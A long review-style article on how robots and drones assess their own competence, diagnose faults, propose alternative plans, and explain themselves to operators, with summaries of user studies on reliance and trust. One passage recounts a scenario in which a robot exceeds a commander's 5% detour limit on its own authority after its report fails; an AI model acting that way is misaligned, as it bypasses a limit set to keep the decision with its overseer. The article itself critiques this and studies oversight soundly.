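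Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without them. Participants also aborted more tasks, possibly because a low rating warned them that the route was hard, so some of the avoided failures may have been aborted missions. Aborting can be the right choice with a real vehicle. Participants' trust in the robot rose slightly, but not significantly.

Competence self-assessment can account for a fault only if self-diagnosis has already found it and updated the model. For example, one group had a robot that made half of its moves at random when driving itself, much like a vehicle with faulty steering. As Conlon and colleagues describe it, the robot still ran its simulations with its normal driving program, so its report would have been that of a healthy robot.

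*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a later system that narrows this gap. The robot compares its observations with its model's predictions throughout the task and recalculates its chances of success when the two diverge. This applies the idea of a residual to the whole mission. It would catch the faulty steering once the robot began missing its turns, although the paper tests it only on a simulated delivery task.

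Engineers have to supply a model for robots that learned their behaviour and have no explicit one. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022) trains a model of the world on recorded runs and simulates the robot's behaviour inside it. *iAm.md* (2026) uses a written description of the robot, which software combines with a map of nearby objects to judge whether the robot can do what someone asks. With the description, the software built a working assessment tool in 50 minutes, and four of ten grasp attempts succeeded. Without it, the software had not finished after 110 minutes, and all 19 grasp attempts had failed. The comparison appears to rest on one build with the description and one without.

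A robot's estimate of its chance of success is more useful if it includes how the robot might fail. In the user study in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), a robot about to move a drink can estimates that it will succeed three times out of five and warns that it may drop the can on the counter. An operator could use the warning to decide what to move out of the way.

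### Diagnosis without a link

A robot can still diagnose itself on board when its communications are jammed, but its report will be delayed. The Swedish company Scaleout, which makes software for running AI models on remote devices, tested this with the Swedish Air Force in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the network had one computer at an air base and another, called BRAVO, in a laboratory in Uppsala. The testers first degraded BRAVO's connection and then cut it.

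BRAVO went on detecting objects at full speed and logged its detections locally. When the link returned, it sent its backlog in a fixed order:

1. a heartbeat, a short signal that it was still running
2. critical alerts
3. drift, meaning signs that incoming data no longer resembled the model's training data
4. updates to the model
5. telemetry, the routine measurements

On a slow link, it matters whether the alert or the telemetry goes first. At the speed of MIRIAM's underwater modem, a 100-byte alert takes about 0.06 seconds, while 10 megabytes of telemetry take more than an hour and a half. If the telemetry went first, the operator might wait that long to learn that the camera had failed. Without a heartbeat, silence from a cut-off device can mean either that all is well or that the device is dead.

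The test provides more evidence about reporting faults than about diagnosing them, because BRAVO was a laboratory computer with no wheels or battery to fail, and drift is the only item on the list that describes its own possible errors. A vehicle that detects a fault while cut off also has to act before anyone reads the alert. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that a drone without a link follows a failsafe approved in advance, which may be to continue a limited task, return, hold or land. He also warns that targeting from a partial or out-of-date picture is risky. A drone with a failing sensor and no link may have a picture that is both partial and out of date.

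### Faults that self-diagnosis misses

Comparing sensors works only if they fail independently. Suppose the scout's software uses satellite positioning to calibrate the camera that tracks the ground. An error in the satellite signal then affects both the satellite and camera speeds, so they agree with each other and disagree with the wheels, which are correct. The pattern in the table would wrongly indicate a wheel fault. Smoke can also blind two cameras at once, and a single failing power supply can disturb every sensor on the vehicle. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing sensors that have as little in common as possible, but few sensors on one small vehicle are completely independent.

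An enemy can cause such errors on purpose. A transmitter that imitates positioning satellites could make the scout's satellite speed read 0.1 metres per second too low. That is far below the alarm threshold of 0.45, yet after an hour the robot's estimated position would be off by 360 metres. The robot could detect the steady difference by averaging over a minute, but a soft tyre produces the same difference, because a smaller wheel turns more often over the same distance. An operator told "possible soft tyre" would have little reason to suspect an attack.

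Perception models pose a harder problem because they can be wrong with high confidence. A model may label a decoy as a truck with 95% confidence even though the camera is undamaged and passes its built-in tests. Residuals help little unless a different kind of sensor observes the same object. A heat sensor might show that the object is cold, but that would not prove it is a decoy, because a real truck parked overnight is also cold.

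Researchers are building warning systems for robots run by vision-language-action models. One common approach scores how abnormal each moment of a run looks. Engineers record the highest score in each of many successful runs and set the alarm just above most of them, so that, for instance, at most 5% of successful runs trigger it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only successful runs in conditions like those used to set the threshold. In a new place, where an operator would most want the warning, false alarms may be much more common. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by training them on altered scenes.

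A limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect real failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the limit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) bounds only false alarms, because frequent ones make a monitor impractical, and relies on experiments to show that its monitor catches failures.

Even when a detector notices that a robot controlled by a learned model is failing, it usually can't tell how. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a method that reads the model's internal activity to predict which of several kinds of failure is under way. In simulation, with seven kinds of failure, two versions of the method identified the right one 34% to 40% of the time in situations like those in training and 20% to 30% of the time in new ones, compared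 with 14% for random guessing. On a real robot with five kinds of failure, they were right 54% to 57% of the time in familiar situations but only 16% to 22% of the time in new ones, about the same as an operator would get by guessing (20%).

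## How does a robot propose another course of action?

A robot that expects to fail at its task is more useful if it can also propose what to do instead. Its planner compares several plans but usually keeps only the one it chooses. To offer alternatives, the software has to run the planner again with something changed.

### Running the planner again

Suppose a drone surveying a valley has burned more fuel than expected because of a headwind. The simplest approach is to update the fuel figure and solve the planning problem again, but this gives the operator only one new plan, with no alternatives to choose from.

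The operator may also have an idea, such as stopping at a forward base to refuel. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes how to test such an idea by forcing it into the plan:

1. The operator picks a type of question, such as "Why is this action not in the plan?", and fills in the action.
2. The software adds a condition to the goal that only this action can satisfy.
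3. The same planner solves the altered problem, so any plan it finds must include the action.
4. The software checks the new plan against the original model.
5. It shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and differences highlighted.

In the paper's warehouse example, a robot called Tom prepares a shelf for a pallet that another robot, Jerry, is bringing. A user who thinks Tom is rushing can make the planner delay that step by at least eight minutes. The new plan finishes 7.5 minutes later than the original, because Tom is then in the way when Jerry arrives. Comparing the two plans shows the user why the early start made sense.

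The researchers tried this on 840 randomly altered problems. For each of the original problems, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds, but in 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. Some alterations led to better plans. One shortened a plan from about 256 time units to 171, because the planner's first plan had not been the best available. An operator's suggestion can therefore reveal a weak plan even when the operator only wanted an explanation.

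The method also does not ensure that a forced action contributes to the goal, so the drone's planner could satisfy the operator by landing at the forward base and taking off again without refuelling.

If the operator has nothing particular in mind, the software has to find plans that differ in ways that matter. A planner's ten best routes may be the same route with slightly different turns. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Cities to Games*, avoid this by having someone name the features of interest first. The planner finds a plan, rules out all others with the same combination of features, and repeats. For the town of St Andrews, this produced land-use plans with different scores for sustainability and variety. For the drone, the features could be how much of the valley it surveys and which way it flies home. This version of the method does not look for the most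 efficient plan of each kind, so a planner for a drone short of fuel would need to add that.

### Scoring the path the operator had in mind

Contrastive explanations work the same way, except that they use the operator's alternative to explain the robot's plan. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) develops a version for search and rescue. A simulated robot searches a grid for a hidden target, such as a missing person, while also visiting places the user cares about. A user who expected a different route draws it on the map, and the software scores both routes on each component of the robot's reward.

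In one case, finding the target was worth 500 points and visiting a place of interest was worth 3. The robot found the target in a far corner after a roundabout search. Once its location was known, the user might ask why the robot had not simply gone past the place of interest and on to that corner. That route would indeed have done better on this occasion, scoring 334 against 270. But the robot did not know where the target was, so the fair comparison averages over every place it might have been:

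| | Robot's plan | User's path |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | 0.731 | 0.296 |
| Visiting the place of interest | 0.036 | 0.684 |
| Total value | 366 | 150 |

The first two rows are average frequencies, with later successes counting for less. The totals come from multiplying them by 500 and 3. Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the user that the robot's plan finds the target about twice as often and that the target matters far more than the place of interest. They wrote this explanation by hand and left automating it for later work.

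In another case, the user wanted the robot to visit a more valuable place, but its battery could not take it that far. The software cut the drawn path short where the robot would have had to stop, and the explanation was the battery limit.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the user because the drawn path is fixed, while the robot's plan changes as clues arrive. A human searcher would also change course after seeing a clue, and Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores this.

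### Stating only the missing fact

Often the operator prefers another plan because they lack a fact that the robot has. In model reconciliation, the robot identifies that fact and states only that. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Asked to carry a block across a room, the Fetch picks up the block, tucks in its arm and then drives. A person who does not know that the robot can topple over with its arm out will think the tucking is unnecessary.

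The software starts with a model of what the person believes. It looks for the smallest set of corrections to that model that makes the robot's plan the best one from the person's point of view, and it must solve the planning problem again for each set it tries. In the example, the person doesn't know that driving requires a tucked arm and a lowered body, or that tucking the arm lowers the body. The robot only has to tell the person that it must tuck its arm before it drives, because that correction is enough.

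Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue task. Twenty-seven participants had an outdated map of a damaged building and judged whether the robot's route was the best one. Those who asked for an explanation, which came as corrections to their map, overwhelmingly judged correctly. In a separate exercise, people explained routes to a teammate with a faulty map. Most listed every difference between the maps, but when asked to use as little information as possible, most gave only the fewest differences needed to explain the route.

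A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the operator expects, but its route may be much less efficient. In the 2018 study, the robot's own best routes used 5.5 units on average, and explaining them took about 2.5 corrections to the person's outdated map. Routes that already looked best on that map needed no corrections but used 16 units on average. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different sets of problems, but a drone short of fuel could not manage an increase close to that size.

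Model reconciliation requires the robot to know what the operator believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, and uses a language model to infer from the person's question how their beliefs differ from the robot's model. Model reconciliation also assumes that the robot's model is correct. At the café, the soldier knew about the gunmen and the robot did not, so a robot reconciling models would have tried to correct the soldier. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that the person may respond by correcting the robot, but their method computes only corrections to the person's model.

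### Three plans for a drone short of fuel

Even when robot and operator agree on the facts, they may value the results differently. In this invented example, the drone over the valley can no longer finish its survey and fly home by the safe route. It finds three plans:

| Plan | Area surveyed | Time until landing | Risk of losing the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish, then fly home past an enemy position | 100% | 40 minutes | 8% |
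| Skip the far end and fly home partly under cover | 70% | 30 minutes | 4% |
| Come home now by the safe route | 40% | 10 minutes | 1% |

To rank them, the software gives each plan up to 100 points per column. Area earns one point per percent. Time starts at 100 and loses two points a minute, and risk starts at 100 and loses ten points for each percent. Finishing the survey therefore earns 100, 20 and 20. The designers give area 55% of the weight, time 10% and risk 35%:

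0.55 × 100 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.35 × 20 = 64

The table shows the totals for all three plans, first with these weights and then with five points of weight moved from area to risk. The totals in the last column use the new weights but include a deduction of only five points for each percent of risk.

| Plan | Weights 55/10/35 | Weights 50/10/40 | 50/10/40, gentler risk scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | **64** | 60 | **76** |
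| Skip the far end | 63.5 | 63 | 71 |
| Come home now | 61.5 | **64** | 66 |

The small change in weights reverses the whole ranking, and the change of scale reverses it again. The fuel, the valley and the enemy are the same in every column. Starting from the original weights, moving just one point from area to risk puts "skip the far end" on top, by 63.4 to 63.2.

An operator who sees only "Recommended: finish the survey" could not tell how fragile that advice is. The screen needs to show the minutes and percentages, because a score of 64 hides an 8% risk of losing the drone. It also needs to show at least one serious alternative. Two plans, the number operators compared in the US military's IMPACT experiments, would be enough to reveal a trade-off. Finally, the drone should say how close the decision is, for example, "I recommend finishing, but only just. If losing me mattered slightly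 more to you, I would recommend skipping the far end."

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents software that generates such comparisons automatically. For each objective, the software looks for a plan that does noticeably better on that objective, then fills in a template with what the robot would gain and lose. One of the paper's indoor robots rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would expect 0.4 more collisions on that route. The drone might say, "I could cut the risk of being lost from 8% to 1% by coming home now. However, this would leave 60% of the valley unsurveyed." In the paper's experiment, participants who received these explanations were significantly better at judging whether the robot's plan was the best for a given set of preferences, and more confident in their judgments.

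### A live test with a simulated fuel shortage

The American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin (2025) demonstrated a similar situation with real drones, a Stalker and an Alta X, using several variations of a simulated fuel problem. According to the company's press release, software in the ground control system analysed each one within seconds, generated new plans and displayed them to the operator, who could discuss them with a chat assistant. Once the operator had chosen a plan, the software handed the Stalker's tasks to the Alta X and ordered the Stalker back to base.

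Handing the work to another drone avoids much of the trade-off in the valley, since the survey can continue while the first drone flies home. A drone planning alone could not propose this unless it knew where the other drone was and what it was doing. The ground system had that information, but a drone that relies on the ground system for options loses those options when an enemy jams the link.

The demonstration shows that software can detect a fuel problem, offer options and carry out the one the operator picks. It provides little evidence about how well operators choose. Lockheed Martin does not report how many options appeared, how the software ranked them, what reasons it gave or whether anyone rejected them all.

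### Whoever draws up the list shapes the decision

An operator who picks from a list chooses only among the options the software put there. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a critique of how people discuss military AI, notes that decision-support systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. It warns that framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose, may undermine judgment and careful thought. In the valley case, the designers chose the weights and the risk scale. They could also have left out the second drone, or described an 8% risk of loss as a 92% chance of return.

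Operators' choices are also limited without a list from the robot. An operator who has a minute to decide and no options on the screen will choose among the few that come to mind, and commanders already choose among plans that their staff have drawn up. The objection to lists is strongest when operators cannot see how the options were chosen or add their own.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) and *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) report an online experiment that tested what happens when software narrows the list of actions an operator can choose from. The 274 participants, who were not drone experts, supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as a low battery or strong wind. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software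 left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine situations, it left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a crash.

Participants with a single available action felt less responsible for the crash, and felt they had done less to cause it, than those with two, four or six. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI in their summary, but their detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

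People with only one available action also made more correct decisions, but they had to, because that action was always right. Narrowing six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. The single-action group felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than the other groups did, and these effects grew over the ten rounds. In a longer deployment, boredom could reduce the gain.

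Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, in which the options make no difference. The tenth situation in their study was a pseudo-choice, since no action could have saved the drone. Participants with several options still felt more responsible for the crash than participants with one. Offering several options can therefore make operators feel responsible without giving them control, so felt responsibility is a poor measure of whether a system leaves the decision to them.

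The experiment did not test software that greys out the correct action. With a less accurate system, a single-action menu would cause crashes that the operator could foresee but not prevent. The participants also faced no enemy and no real consequences, so the results may not carry over to soldiers.

### Letting the operator change the list

The most direct remedy is a button that lets the operator add an option. The software could make a plan that includes the suggestion, score it like the others and show it beside them. In the warehouse study, people with highlighted comparisons asked 5.1 questions on average and spent 24 minutes on one plan. An operator whose drone is burning fuel may have time for only one question, so the first list has to be good. Sukkerd and colleagues' method helps because it lists a plan favouring each objective, if one exists, whatever weights the designers chose.

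Greyed-out actions should stay visible, with the reason for excluding them, so that an operator who knows the reason is out of date can overrule the exclusion. Each option also needs an expiry time. If finishing the survey is possible only for the next three minutes, an operator who does not know this may lose the option while deciding.

Operators could also set the priorities themselves. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a ground robot that must carry a wounded soldier to surgery. It offers a route that is fast but exposed, one that is partly covered and one that is slow but hidden. The commander sees estimates of time, exposure, energy use and mechanical failure, and explores how speed affects the risk of detection. The commander then chooses the partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed and orders the robot to send a recommendation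 if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey.

Later in the story, a fallen tree blocks the track and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The robot tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour on its own authority. Hepworth and colleagues present this as initiative within the commander's intent. Yet the 5% limit was meant to return the decision to the commander, and the robot exceeded it without that decision because the message failed.

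## Do explanations help operators know when to rely on a robot?

Researchers measure calibrated reliance by giving people a robot that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow its right advice and reject its wrong advice. Reported trust and the overall rate of obedience are easier to measure but can mislead, because people may obey a robot they say they trust little, and a high rate of obedience is good only if the robot is usually right. Most such experiments with robots and unmanned vehicles have used simulations, with students or online workers as the operators.

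### A scout with a broken camera

In the 2016 café experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each of 220 participants one version of the scout robot for three missions. Half the versions were always right, and the other half had the faulty camera. The study tested the bare verdict, the three-sensor report, the confidence level and a report that added only the chemical sensor's and camera's findings to the verdict.

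The table shows the results for the faulty robot. A decision counted as correct if the participant wore gear in a dangerous building or went without it in a safe one.

| Report | Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Verdict, chemical sensor and camera | 4.28 | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Verdict and all three sensors | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
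| Verdict and confidence level | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Reporting findings from all three sensors helped a great deal, as did reporting the confidence level, and the two did not differ significantly. Reporting findings from only the chemical sensor and the camera did not help. Participants who had worked out that the camera missed gunmen still could not tell whether the next building held any, but hostile voices picked up by the microphone gave them a reason to put on gear. With the reliable robot, no report made a significant difference, probably because there were no errors to catch.

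The comparison in the table is less clean than it looks. Wang and colleagues added the two successful reports in a second round of the study, after the two-sensor report failed, and also cut a sentence about the need for gear. They excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. If the least patient people dropped out, the explanations would look more effective than they were.

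The exclusions cannot account for the result, however. Wang and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of the two successful reports with the faulty robot. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis, includes 21 of the people who got the three-sensor report and 23 of those who got the confidence level. Even if everyone missing had failed every mission, the success rates would have been about 79% and 89%, still far above the 52% for the verdict alone.

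### What the confidence level changed

In the 2018 study, Wang and colleagues tested the confidence level on people closer to the intended users, 61 students aged 18 to 23 from a military school in the United States. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, with a new version of the robot each time. The robot was right about 12 of the buildings (80%) in each mission. It gave only its verdict in half of the missions and added a confidence level in the other half.

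| | Verdict only | With confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Feeling of understanding the robot (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty part (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

A participant who always obeyed the robot would have been right 80% of the time. Participants who saw only the robot's verdict did worse than that, so using their own judgment lowered their accuracy. Those who also saw its confidence level did about five points better than the robot alone.

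The published totals mix right and wrong advice, but it is possible to separate them. The calculation assumes that a decision counted as correct only if it matched the building's true state, as in 2016. If *r* is the share of right advice that participants followed and *w* the share of wrong advice, then:

advice followed = 0.8r + 0.2w

correct decisions = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

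w = (advice followed − correct decisions + 0.2) / 0.4

For the verdict alone, this is (0.893 − 0.69 + 0.2) / 0.4, or 1.01. A share cannot exceed 1, but the published 69% may be a rounded figure, and 69.4% would bring the result just under 1. With the confidence level, *w* is (0.789 − 0.851 + 0.2) / 0.4, or about 0.35. Putting these values back into the first equation gives *r*:

| | Verdict only | With confidence level |
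|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | Nearly all | About 35% |
| Right advice followed | About 87% | About 90% |

In a mission with three wrong reports, participants who heard only the verdict followed all three, while those also given the confidence level followed about one. Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting wrong advice, which is what an explanation should achieve. This result assumes that needlessly wearing gear in an empty building is an incorrect decision. The 2018 paper defines a correct decision only by an example, "ending in safety", and if needlessly wearing gear also counted as correct, rejecting wrong advice would account for a different share of the improvement.

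Wang and colleagues give a simpler argument for the same conclusion. When the robot gave its confidence level, participants followed 78.9% of its advice, close to the 80% that was right. But a person who followed 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice would also follow 80% overall, and would make the correct decision only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The overall rate at which people followed advice therefore doesn't show whether they rejected the wrong advice.

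The confidence level worked because it fell when another sensor contradicted the camera. If all the sensors had failed together, the robot would have reported high confidence when it was wrong, misleading the soldier.

### Trust and understanding as measures

When the robot gave only its verdict, participants rated their trust in it at just 2.99 out of 7 but still followed almost 90% of its advice. Their distrust did not protect them, and it may even have come from following advice that led them into danger.

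Wang and colleagues' 2017 analysis of the 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot supports this reading. It compared trust after each mission with how participants had behaved during it. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with the share of correct decisions (0.54) than with the share of advice followed (0.28). Trust was highest among people who had ignored a wrong report and then followed the next right one. A rise in trust after an explanation may therefore mean that people have learned when the robot is wrong rather than become gullible.

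Ratings of understanding, which the comparison of MIRIAM's explanation styles relied on, are less dependable. In the 2018 study, participants who saw the robot's confidence level felt that they understood the robot better, although the number didn't show how it reached its verdict. They were also worse at naming the part that needed repair than participants who had no explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that people without an explanation had to work out what was wrong themselves, while the others let the number guide them.

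The drop in fault-finding matters to a military unit because, although the soldier gets through the town safely, the robot may go out the next day with the same broken camera.

The 2018 study also tested an apology in which some versions of the robot acknowledged each error and promised to update their algorithms back at base. This had no significant effect on trust, obedience or correct decisions. Participants never saw the robot improve, since each version lasted only one mission.

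### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

The soldier at the café receives one verdict at a time, but in IMPACT, a US military research project on how one operator can direct several unmanned vehicles, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. The operator also had a commander's intentions to follow and a stream of intelligence messages, only some of which were relevant. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, describes two experiments of this kind.

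One study compared three displays. The first showed only the plan, and the second added the reasons for it, such as a vehicle's speed and how much of the area its sensors covered. The third also listed uncertainties, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The figures for the plan alone are derived from the gains that Bhaskara reports.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
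|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

With the plan alone, operators caught wrong recommendations only slightly more often than by chance. The reasons helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. The statements of uncertainty did little to increase acceptance of good plans but raised the rejection rate for bad ones by another 14 points. Decisions took no longer, and operators did not report a heavier workload.

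A plausible explanation is that a statement of uncertainty shows the operator which part of the plan to doubt, while a list of reasons does not. For example, an operator who has just received a patrol report about fog, and reads that the effect of fog is uncertain, knows to doubt the part of the plan that fog could affect.

In this experiment, the software's recommendation was sometimes wrong, but the information behind it was always accurate. Operators could trust every reason they read and only had to judge whether the reasons supported the plan. In newer robots, a language model might invent a reason, or a driving model's explanation might not match its path. Operators would then lack the accurate information they used here to catch errors.

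In the other IMPACT experiment, the simplest display gave reasons for the software's recommendations, the next added predicted results, and the fullest added uncertainty. Operators also saw what the software had assumed, such as "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly". They accepted correct recommendations most often with the fullest display but rated it the least usable. The evidence is thin because the researchers published no statistical tests for these comparisons.

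### When extra information hurts

Bhaskara's review of five studies finds that giving operators a system's reasons tends to improve their decisions, while further detail sometimes makes them worse. In the RoboLeader study, participants guided a convoy while answering messages from headquarters and watching for threats. When the software gave its reason for a change of route, they accepted wrong advice significantly less often. Adding the age of the report, shown as "1 hour", which looked like a distance, cancelled the benefit. In another study, participants planned a route for a squad of soldiers and a robot. Those whose display also predicted the resources each route would use burned more fuel than those who saw only the reasons.

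Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm operators. That may be right, but the studies support it only weakly. Three of them asked participants about their workload, and none found that a more detailed display increased it. The RoboLeader message was also only a few characters longer than the one that worked, and an ambiguous detail can mislead even an operator with attention to spare.

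Participants accepted more of RoboLeader's wrong advice with the ambiguous message than with the reason alone, yet they trusted RoboLeader significantly more with the ambiguous message. Here too, trust did not reveal the problem, and designers who chose the message that operators trusted more would have chosen the worse one.

### Accepting good advice without catching the bad

Later experiments used software that made more varied mistakes. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions in which they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles. The software's recommendation was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, a detailed display showed how the software had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover it, with a symbol for each environmental factor the software had considered.

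The detailed display made participants faster and better overall at telling right advice from wrong. They improved because they accepted more right advice, but they rejected wrong advice no more often than with the simpler display. They had become more willing to agree, which is a more serious problem when a mistake loses a vehicle than when it wastes fuel.

The kind of error the software made probably explains this. Sometimes its calculation left out a relevant factor that appeared on the map, such as rain on one vehicle's route. To catch the error, a participant had to notice that a symbol was missing from the calculation, which is harder than noticing something wrong on the screen. A second program could compare the factors on the map with those the software had counted and mark any difference, so that the operator saw "rain: not counted" instead of a gap.

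The paper also summarises related experiments. Two found the same shift towards agreement. Another found that a more detailed display made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. In a fourth, participants learned beforehand how reliable the software was, and the detailed display helped them reject wrong advice only from the less reliable software. Again, operators seem to check less when they expect few errors.

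### When a confidence level is worth showing

About half of the 131 students also saw a label saying the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had been trained to read as 90% and 60%. The label brought no overall benefit. Participants paid attention to it, since they rejected more advice when the software was only somewhat confident, but they rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

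This label was useful only as a prompt to check the advice, because even the less confident advice was right 60% of the time. Each label appeared on half of the missions. A participant who always accepted the advice would be right 75% of the time. One who rejected all advice marked "somewhat" confident would be right on 90% of the highly confident missions and 40% of the others, an average of 65%.

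An earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft found that confidence levels reduced automation bias. Advice marked as low in confidence was right only 25% of the time. If half of the advice had been marked this way, always following the advice would have been right 57% of the time, and rejecting only that half would have raised this to 82%.

This helps reconcile the vehicle study with the café. A confidence level changes the best decision when the advice is probably wrong, or when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. At the café, an injury loses the soldier far more time than changing gear, so the soldier should wear gear whenever the chance of danger is above about 22%, even if the building is probably safe. In the vehicle study, all wrong choices of vehicle counted equally.

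The label also gave no clue about where to look, unlike the IMPACT statement about fog. The vehicle study may have understated the value of labels, because participants had nothing else to do. Studies found that alarms signalling the likelihood of danger helped when people had a second task, as operators in the field usually do.

### Do operators understand the situation better?

Some experiments measure situation awareness directly by asking questions during a mission, and their results conflict even for similar displays. Boyce and colleagues tested their icon display for an infantry squad's robot on 45 students in three groups, which saw one, two or all three levels of transparency. Neither situation awareness nor workload differed significantly between the groups. With about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

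In a later study of the same kind of robot, one of the five in Bhaskara's review, the simulation paused whenever the robot met an obstacle, and participants answered questions about its status, reasons and expected results. Participants who saw its reasons and predictions understood both better than those who saw only the reasons. When the display also included uncertainty, scores were not significantly better than with any other display. The display had no effect on how well participants knew the robot's current status, which every version showed.

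In both experiments participants watched the robot and did not have to approve or reject anything, which may matter. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 articles that found an overall trend towards better situation awareness and performance from transparency. Transparency showed the most promise, without adding workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. The review reports no such general benefit for people who only monitor.

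The thesis also reports an experiment with 34 ship navigators, who supervised a system that steered vessels to avoid collisions. The amount of reasoning the system showed affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. This evidence is useful because professional navigators can judge whether giving way to a particular ship makes sense, while students who have just learned a simulation can judge little beyond what the screen shows.

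### Drones that explain a mistaken belief

Supervisors often have to deal with a drone that faithfully reports detecting something that is not there. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a study of such cases. Inexperienced operators and experts watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds, in which one or more drones changed their behaviour in response to events. The screen always explained the drone's assessment of the situation, whether or not it was correct.

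In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. In another, a drone correctly recognised mist and changed how it flew. Two recordings showed a pair of drones, one of which failed to recognise an event. In the last, one drone acted correctly but asked for human help.

An explanation that accurately reports a drone's reasoning can help a supervisor even when the drone is wrong. Suppose a drone changes course because it has mistaken a fallen log for a person. If it reports that it is "tracking a person," the supervisor can check the camera image, see the log, and call the drone off, whereas "changing course" gives the supervisor nothing to object to. Without an image, or with ten drones to watch, the supervisor would accept the drone's mistake.

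A drone that fails to recognise an event is harder to supervise. It has no new belief to report, so its explanation describes a normal flight. Supervisors can catch the error only by noticing the event themselves. The missing rain symbol in the vehicle study showed the same weakness.

Researchers can show people a recording to test whether they understand what a drone is doing, but not whether they would step in, or do so in time, because the recording continues whatever they decide.

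### Explanations that discourage checking

The strongest evidence that explanations can do harm comes from outside robotics. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and some also saw a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, people with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone, but adding rationales increased agreement with the AI without further improving decisions.

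*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a 2026 revision that goes further. According to the revision, bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with a rationale did not. The researchers found that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. People accepted the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves, so they threw out more ideas that a panel of experts thought should go forward.

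An override in this experiment was "productive" if it agreed with the expert panel, so the standard of correctness was an opinion. The press described the screeners as experienced, but the D^3 Institute at Harvard counts 72 experts and 156 non-experts among them. There is also no quick way to check a written argument about whether an invention will succeed, whereas a soldier who hears that the microphone picked up hostile voices can listen at the door.

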